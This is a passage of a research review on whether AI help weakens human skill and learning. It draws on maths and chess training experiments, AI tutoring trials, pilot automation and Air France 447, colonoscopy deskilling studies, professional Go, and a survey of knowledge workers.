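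It would be more worrying if AI made people less persistent, because someone who gives up easily will learn less of everything. Only Liu and colleagues measured this directly, by counting skipped problems. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping lowers the solve rate. But even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half the gap in solve rates in each experiment (9 of 17 percentage points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13), and wrong answers account for the rest. Each participant worked on the same kind of problem throughout, so the experiments can't show whether people who give up on fractions after using AI would give up on anything else.

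Participants in the fraction experiment also had little reason to persist, since they earned the same however they performed. Wu and colleagues paid people for each puzzle they solved in the final phase, and the AI groups were as accurate as the others in that phase. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, so the obvious next step is to repeat the fraction experiment and pay for correct answers.

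A contrast effect could also make people give up. After a run of instant answers, working out a fraction by hand may feel slower and more tedious than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. If so, people might recover within hours, once they got used to the normal pace again. The fraction experiments can't distinguish this from a lasting loss of persistence, because the test came immediately after the help. The disappearing panel in the second experiment controlled for the interruption, but losing a few worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing GPT-5.

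Other studies give little support to a contrast effect. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who used AI found the coding tasks easier than people who didn't, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard. A strong contrast effect would have made the quiz seem harder to those who had just lost their assistant. A contrast effect also can't plausibly explain a gap that Barcaui measured 45 days later.

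Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 was an accidental test of what happens when people lose AI help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After the block, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Suddenly losing AI therefore doesn't always make people do worse. The beginners may have improved because they had been accepting bad suggestions from ChatGPT, which has since become much better at programming.

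Finally, people may misjudge what they can do alone. After searching the internet, they might mistake what they found for their own knowledge, overestimate their skill and stop studying too early. They might also underestimate their skill and give up on problems they could have solved. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, but the researchers didn't ask participants to predict their own scores. Shen and Tamkin's AI users reported learning less than the others, so they were at least partly aware of what they had missed.

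Teachers and employers can make the same mistake about a student or trainee if they judge that person by AI-assisted work. Wu and colleagues tried to predict how well people would solve puzzles alone from how well they had done in the 20-minute phase. For people who had used AI in that phase, the predictions were too high on average.

### Skills and basic capacities

The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in a short review, *Is AI making us stupid?*, that the harm is likely to be limited. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. People acquire and keep skills by practising, so leaving the practice to AI will almost certainly weaken those skills. The psychologists expect basic abilities to be more resilient.

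The main reason is that researchers have mostly failed to improve these abilities. People who train on a memory task get better at that task but hardly improve at others. Cash and colleagues argue that if weeks of extra training barely raise working memory, leaving some work to a chatbot may not lower it much either.

But an ability that training barely improves could still decline with disuse. Extra food won't make a well-fed child much taller, but a hungry child may stop growing. Most adults already use their working memory all day, so a little training adds almost nothing. We can't infer much from that about what would happen if they stopped using it for years.

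Cash and colleagues note an important exception, which is that schooling seems to modestly improve basic abilities. Years of mental work in childhood may therefore strengthen abilities that a training course can't. So they leave open whether long-term reliance on AI, or reliance in early childhood, could do harm. The fall in Norwegian men's test scores also suggests that people's surroundings can lower performance on mental tests, although those tests measure skills as well as basic abilities.

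If the review is right, a population that relied on AI could still relearn what it had forgotten. That would weaken Russell's claim that lost know-how is very hard to recover, though not for a sudden breakdown.

People also disagree about how much it matters if only particular skills fade. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* argues that if directions are always available and rarely wrong, you will arrive whether they come from your brain or your phone, a point that follows from Clark's view of the mind. But Liu and colleagues argue that fractions and reading still matter when a tool can do them, because children need them to learn algebra and critical reasoning. A child who never learns to divide fractions may not understand much of later mathematics, while an adult who has forgotten how has lost very little.

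## Experiments with AI designed to teach

The fraction experiments couldn't show whether hints are safer than answers, because people chose which to ask for. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) removed that choice in a study of nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. The school had randomly assigned students to its regular classes, and the researchers gave each of about fifty classes one of three ways to practise maths.

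In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to help the student solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had more detailed instructions.

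| Average score | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base helped students a lot during practice but lowered their exam scores by 5.4 percentage points. The researchers call this a 17% reduction because it is measured against a baseline of 32.1%. The effect size is about 0.2, almost the same as Liu and colleagues found in their corrected fraction experiment.

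GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its users then did as well in the exam as students who had worked from books. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so the tutor could have slightly raised or lowered their exam scores. This is a good result for anyone worried about harm, but a little disappointing as teaching, because one might expect students who did twice as well in practice to learn more.

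### What GPT Tutor changed

GPT Tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, along with teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them. The instructions also told GPT-4 to give hints without revealing the answer. GPT Base had neither the solutions nor the rule about hints, so the exam results alone can't show which of the two caused the difference in results.

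The solutions mattered because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students who copied from it often copied mistakes, and they might have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, tested this by comparing problems that GPT-4 usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. GPT-4's mistakes accounted for nearly all the difference between the two chatbots during practice. On a problem that GPT-4 always solved, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did.

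GPT-4's mistakes seem to explain only about a third of the loss in the exam. The researchers' equation gives a loss of about 5.5 points with GPT-4's average error rates and 3.5 points with no errors. The other two-thirds seems to come from letting GPT-4 do the work, which fits the researchers' view that students used it as a crutch. But the 3.5-point estimate is rough, and the true figure could be zero.

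Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so wrong answers should do less harm. The greater accuracy presumably also makes copying more tempting.

The students also had an incentive to copy, because their practice scores counted towards their final grades. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Students don't seem to have noticed how the tools affected their learning. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less than other students, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

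### Chess players who knew better

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025), in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, tested whether people who notice the harm from using AI then change their habits. They studied 216 members of chess clubs, who trained at home for 12 weeks on a platform built for the study. The players had good reason to try hard, because they had all been training for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150 (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

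They practised against a chess program set to their own level. At important moments, an alert signalled that a very good move was available without revealing it. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone got these alerts, but a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. The button was the only difference between the groups, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the platform.

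After 12 weeks, the players with the button had improved by 30% and the others by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by Poulidis, explains that the players did worse when tested without AI, but it doesn't name the scale behind the percentages. The finding that players with the button gained less than half as much as the others is therefore safer to rely on than either figure alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training ended. None of the fraction experiments included such a later test.

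The players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, or roughly once every three or four moves. They knew this was hurting their training. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Forty percent of the players with the button said they would want future training to have no tips, the most popular choice in that group.

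A machine that learned these players' preferences from their behaviour, as Russell proposes, would have concluded that they wanted more help every week.

Part of the gap comes from less practice, since the players with the button finished 24% fewer training games. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, that would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%. More than half of the gap would remain unexplained. Poulidis attributes the loss to requests on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests on very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. That explanation is plausible, but comparing types of requests gives weaker evidence than comparing the two groups, because players chose when to press the button.

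Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. Having it hurt players less if they had already been spending many hours a week on chess, but it still hurt them.

Neither group got worse at chess. Glessmer points out that both improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, although people who sign up for 12 weeks of training may be keener than those who don't. The button made players improve less than they otherwise would have, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

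### AI teaching that raised scores

De Simone and colleagues (2025), in the World Bank report *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, randomly chose which secondary-school students in Benin City, Nigeria, could attend a six-week after-school programme. The students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4, while a teacher guided the sessions. The comparison group got nothing extra, which affects how impressive the gains are. At the end, the students in the programme did better than the others on a written test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, with an effect size of about 0.3. They also did better in the school's own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had.

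This is encouraging, because the exam was not written to suit the programme. But the students had also spent extra hours on English for six weeks, with a teacher in the room. A fair test of the chatbot would compare them with students who got the same hours and teacher but no chatbot.

Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, made a much tougher comparison, between an AI tutor and a class where students worked through problems together with help from instructors. Almost 200 physics students at Harvard each learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. The researchers prepared worked solutions for the tutor, which it revealed one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson and typically spent less time on it. However, they had only two lessons and took the test straight after each one, and Harvard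 students may be better than most at working alone.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors. Eedi is a maths platform that British schools use in lessons, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. The trial had 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, she received either a pre-written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, chosen at random, a human tutor worked alone. In the others, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved or changed it before the student saw it.

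The best measure of learning was the first question in the next unit, which students answered before getting more help. They got it right 56% of the time after a written hint, 61% after a chat with a human tutor and 66% after a chat with LearnLM. The advantage over written hints is convincing, although a chat takes longer than reading a hint, and the extra time may have helped. The lead over human tutors is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Students could get LearnLM one day and a human the next, so the trial can't show the effect of months with either.

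In another American trial, tutors used the AI instead of students. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 online maths tutors who taught children in grades 3 to 6. A randomly chosen half had an AI button that suggested what to write when a child made a mistake, and the others worked as usual. Children passed a short test at the end of 66% of sessions when their tutor had the button, and 62% when the tutor didn't. The button helped most with the tutors their company had rated lowest. Their students passed in 65% of sessions with the button and 56% without it.

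Wang and colleagues had originally planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year maths test, but found no significant effect on scores. This isn't strong evidence against the tool, because the trial lasted only seven weeks and most children kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't.

The trial did not show how using the button affected the tutors' own skills. A tutor who reads good questions off a screen for a year might learn to ask them herself, or might stop thinking of her own. Wang and colleagues want to find out how much of the skill tutors keep. In the LearnLM trial, three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned new ways to question students, but nobody tested whether they taught better without the AI.

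### Which features go with the gains

| Form of help | Could students get the answer on request? | Role of a teacher or tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | Yes | In the room | Worse than books and notes |
| GPT Tutor | No | In the room | Same as books and notes |
| Chess alerts with a button | Yes | Coached players separately | Less than half the gain from alerts alone |
| Copilot in Nigeria | Yes | Guided the sessions | Better than no programme |
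| Physics tutor at Harvard | One step at a time | None | Better than a class |
| LearnLM | No | Checked every message | Better than written hints |
| Tutor CoPilot | No | Did the teaching | Slightly better than tutors alone |

Students who could get the answer on request generally did badly. The exception was in Nigeria, where a teacher guided the work and the comparison group had no programme. But the trials differ in so many ways that a pattern across seven rows is weak evidence. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies of university students, found that results did not differ significantly by length of study, type of task or choice of chatbot. Experiments that change one feature at a time are more useful.

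One such experiment supports making people try first. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), 251 people made a series of decisions. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing, some chose first and then got an explanation as feedback, and the rest got only minimal feedback. People who saw the recommendation did best while they had it. Afterwards, those who had received explanations as feedback had made about a third of the possible improvement. Those who had seen recommendations had made about a fifth, no more than those given minimal feedback. The chess alerts and LearnLM also gave explanations after the attempt.

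Hints are probably safer than answers, but the main evidence comes from GPT Tutor, which was also given the correct solutions, so its results may not be due to hints alone. Hints can teach people something. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics*, Pardos and Bhandari found that people who got help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those who got no help gained about 2%.

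The chess study compared allowing unlimited requests for help with allowing none. Hamsa Bastani suggests a limit in between, such as a 30-second wait before each hint or a fixed number of hints per session. This seems sensible, but she and her colleagues haven't shown that it works. When Wu and colleagues charged people for help with logic puzzles, those charged less asked for it more often, so even a small charge can change how much help people take.

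A teacher's presence isn't enough by itself. Every class that used GPT Base had a teacher and another staff member in the room, but their job was to stop students from opening other websites. The Harvard students worked at home, so a teacher's presence isn't always necessary either. A teacher who takes part in the learning probably helps more. In The Laconia Daily Sun, economists at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse describe a chatbot that guided students' reasoning. They report higher exam scores among students who used it and also discussed the material with one another, though the discussion could have helped as much as the chatbot.

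An AI system can also help by choosing what a student should try next. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a trial in which all the students had the same AI tutor, but only some got problems in a personalized order. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. This seems a promising use of AI, because the student still does all the work.

### Study modes and the off switch

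OpenAI and Google now offer the public tools similar to GPT Tutor. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini a week or so later. Both are meant to take a student through a problem in steps, with questions, hints and short quizzes, before giving the answer. Unlike GPT Tutor, they don't normally have a teacher's solution and notes for each problem.

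A student can also switch these modes off and ask the ordinary chatbot for the answer. None of the trials above tested either mode with students free to do that. Classes with GPT Tutor couldn't change to GPT Base, and students in the LearnLM trial couldn't bypass the tutor. The LearnLM trial comes closest to testing Google's product, because Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini. But the trial wasn't independent, and a qualified teacher read every message from the tutor before it was sent.

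The teachers approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. The most common reason for their edits was pacing, at 44%. LearnLM would keep prompting a student to explain an answer after she had understood it and wanted to move on. A student using a study mode alone has nobody to step in when she loses patience, and she can always switch to the ordinary chatbot.

The chess players were keen to improve and knew that the button was bad for them, but they still pressed it more every week. Many students care less about their homework than these players cared about chess, so I expect a lot of them would leave study mode as soon as a problem got hard, which is when hints would help most.

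One easy remedy would be to let students lock the mode before they start work, for an hour or until they finish an assignment. Some would never use the lock, but 40% of the players with the button would have chosen to train without any tips, and a lock would let people like them make that choice before the first difficult position.

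## Records from pilots, doctors and Go players

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some doctors and professional Go players have used AI for several years, much longer than the trials of AI help lasted.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how a reliable machine can leave an expert unprepared for when it fails. She wrote mainly about factories that run a continuous process, such as chemical plants, and took some examples from aircraft.

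Her argument starts with engineers who think human operators are unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do it for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have trouble telling which of its decisions are wrong.

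Taking over from the automatic system is harder still. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who only watches the system for years becomes more like a beginner. He also forgets how the plant behaves, and he has no feel for what it has been doing that day. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but nobody can do that in an emergency. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, which demand more skill than usual from an operator who is out of practice.

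Bainbridge saw that automation could lead to never-skilling. The people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience.

Bainbridge wanted operators to practise, either by controlling the real plant for a short time each shift or by using a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators have the fewest real alarms to learn from. Some operators were keen to practise. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

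Automation can make accidents less common even when it weakens operators' skills. Suppose a plant has ten emergencies a year and its operators mishandle 1% of them, which causes one accident every ten years. Automation then cuts emergencies to one a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 5%. Each emergency is five times as likely to end in an accident, but the plant has an accident only once every 20 years.

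### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated planes. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' mistakes.

The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer) turned off. When they had to fly without either on the way to the airport, they strayed off course in only one of 48 attempts, but had a little more trouble with height and speed.

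They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. In one test they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally follows the route. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three flew below the minimum height. Nearly all could still work the old equipment, so the difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

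The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. When the altimeter was wrong, every pilot noticed something was odd, but five of the 16 didn't check the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots before they got used to automation, or compare them with pilots who had never had it, so some might always have been poor navigators. But the pattern matches the results of a 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft, but had forgotten many of the procedures.

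Attention may matter as much as practice. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suspect that these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. If so, a pilot who keeps working out the plane's position for herself might keep her navigation skills even with the automation on. The study had only 16 pilots, so this evidence is only suggestive.

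### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer protected the plane from stalling.

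AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts that the captain had already left the cockpit to two co-pilots. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned it. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

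The accident fits Bainbridge's argument in some ways, because the pilots had to take over suddenly, at night, from a machine that had been doing the work for hours. The BEA put the accident down partly to the crew's control inputs and to their failure to connect the lost airspeed with the procedure for it, which is mainly to hold a set nose angle and engine power. It also criticised the information the crew had. No display made it clear that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director at times indicated that they should raise the nose. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed became very low, so it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

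The BEA found that the pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so ordinary flights had given them little chance to learn. This was never-skilling rather than deskilling, and the BEA didn't conclude that years on autopilot had eroded a skill they once had. Better training could have prevented the crash without any change to the autopilot, and so could better probes. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes were deficient, and AVweb reports that work to modify the aircraft began two days before the crash.

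Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so one crash can't show how well most pilots cope. The simulator study is better evidence, because its last test gave the 747 pilots false airspeed readings. Fifteen of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France pilots should have done, but only five added power. Eight set off the warning at least four times. All but one eventually worked out what was wrong.

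### What regulators ask of airlines

American airlines have had to train pilots for this kind of failure since 2019. In a simulator, pilots must practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Since 2016, European regulators have required training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

Regulators are less strict about ordinary flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path advises airlines to have a policy on manual flying. This is only advice, so how much practice pilots get still depends on them and their airlines.

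The practice may also miss what pilots most need. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left the flight director on, which gives them practice at moving the controls but not at deciding where to go. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigation and at diagnosing faults, and think simple computer simulators might be enough for this. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Bainbridge made a similar point about faults that nobody has thought of.

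### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and removes those that could turn into cancer, called adenomas. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI can help by drawing a box around anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

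| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% made headlines as proof that AI was making doctors worse. The drop is unlikely to be chance alone, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

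But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists, and did 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have spent less time on each examination, and the researchers had no record of how long they looked. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which would happen anyway if those high rates had been partly luck.

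The last row of the table is a reason to take these explanations seriously. In a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight points. In Poland, doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had a few months earlier without it, although that difference could be chance. The overall rate after AI arrived, combining days with and without it, was 24%. If the drop was real, either the AI made the doctors less careful even while it was helping them, or something else had changed.

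Budzyń and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the doctors, suggesting that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths. This would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and the researchers argue that the skills of such experienced people would not normally change much in a few months. That argument also makes it unlikely that three months of using AI had erased the doctors' skill.

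It is also unclear how much the patients were harmed. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per examination as before. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial of what happens when doctors lose the AI completely. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

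| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and made no clear difference to the others. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. The 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the most examinations in the last phase, rather than lasting improvement. When Pedersen and colleagues compared each doctor's own results over time, the improvement almost disappeared.

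Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both results could be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A lapse of attention might last only as long as doctors keep switching between working with AI and without it. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss nearly as big as the Polish one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

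A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill doctors, but acknowledges that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, so the study can't show whether they would have improved more without AI.

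The colonoscopy studies so far have produced one worrying result and two reassuring ones. None of the three randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a long period. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between the two.

### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

All the doctors in these studies could do a colonoscopy before they first used AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100. A doctor who has had AI's boxes on her screen since her first day may never learn to search the bowel properly. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

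Something similar has already happened in surgery, with robots rather than AI. In a 2019 study called *Shadow Learning*, Matthew Beane found that trainees in American hospitals got much less practice when surgeons operated with a robot. In open surgery, the surgeon needs a trainee's hands. With the robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything from a console while the trainee watches, so surgeons taught less without meaning to. Most trainees finished with little skill at robotic surgery, and the few who became good at it had found unofficial ways to practise.

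*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals keep AI away from trainees until they are competent, but this would harm the trainees' patients. With AI, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable growth in about 76 more patients per 1,000 than without it. A hospital could avoid some of that harm by letting a trainee search each section of the bowel alone, then switching the AI on for a second look before she moves the camera away. She would get practice and find out what she had missed, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. The examination would take longer, and no study has tested whether trainees would learn more.

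### Professional Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Within a couple of years, anyone with a good computer could run a program stronger than any human.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of the professionals' moves had changed little for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also played more new moves, meaning moves that nobody had made in that position in the recorded games, and the new moves became better.

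This is also a before-and-after comparison, but a much stronger one than the Polish study. It uses more than 60 years of earlier games, while the Polish study had three months of earlier data, and no other change in Go around 2016 could plausibly explain such a sudden improvement.

Some of the improvement probably comes from memorisation. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well without necessarily understanding them. In a separate study of professional games, Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the opening. But professionals memorised openings long before AI, and a player who remembers a better one plays better even without the machine.

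Not everyone was happier. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said one reason was that even the best human could no longer be the best player.

### What decides between decline and improvement

Professional Go players have to choose every move of a match alone, but afterwards they can go through the game with the program and see where their chances dropped. The program therefore corrects their attempts instead of replacing them, and does so while they still remember what they were thinking. The club chess players who could reveal the best move during practice games had much the same technology, but they improved less than half as much as players without that option.

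The rules of competition matter as much as the way players study. A professional's income depends on how well she plays unaided, and the authorities punish players who use AI during matches. In 2020, the Korean Go association suspended a teenage professional for a year for doing so in an online match. In most other jobs, employers pay for a result, such as a safe flight or a correct diagnosis, and don't mind how much of it came from a machine. Programmers who let AI write code for an unfamiliar library learned less about it, but they still finished the task. When nobody rewards unaided skill, people have to maintain it in their own time or out of pride, as Bainbridge's night-shift operators seem to have done.

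Feedback also differs between occupations. A Go program shows within seconds how much a bad move reduced the player's chances of winning. A doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, because the adenoma could take ten years to become a cancer and may never do so. A pilot who has stopped keeping track of her position gets no sign of the lapse while the computer is working. People who get so little feedback could lose a skill without noticing, so they would have no reason to practise more.

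Go is good evidence that experts can learn from a machine that is better than they are, but weak evidence that they will do so in ordinary work. Professional Go still exists because people enjoy watching humans play each other, but few patients would have a similar reason to choose a doctor who works without a machine's help.

An occupation can deliberately copy some of the conditions of Go. Aviation has gone furthest, with compulsory simulator sessions and regular checks of what pilots can do when systems fail. Medicine has no general equivalent for doctors who use AI. The Polish researchers could measure how well doctors performed without AI only because the clinics were taking part in a trial in which doctors worked without it on some days.

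## What surveys and usage records show about reliance on AI

Researchers can't score most people's use of AI the way they can score a landing, a colonoscopy or a game of Go, so they have asked people about their habits or analysed their conversations with chatbots.

### A survey of knowledge workers

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly. Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other six researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Participants each described three tasks they had done with AI, and said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

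The researchers defined critical thinking as six mental activities from a classification of learning goals by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues. For each task, they asked whether each activity took more or less effort with AI than it would have without it.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% |
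| Applying knowledge to a new problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 16% |

This is a broad definition. Few people would say that someone had stopped thinking critically because a chatbot found a fact for her. The last row is closest to the ordinary meaning of critical thinking, and it has the smallest share of people who reported less effort and the largest share who reported more. A lawyer in the survey complained that AI made up information to support his argument, so he had to spend time checking it.

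People who were more confident that AI could do a task were less likely to say they had thought critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, so someone who would otherwise report critical thinking in 60% of tasks would report it in about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report critical thinking, but this link was weaker, and one extra point would raise the 60% to about 66%. People with more confidence in the AI also reported less effort in five of the six activities. Those with more confidence in themselves reported slightly more effort in applying knowledge and judging quality.

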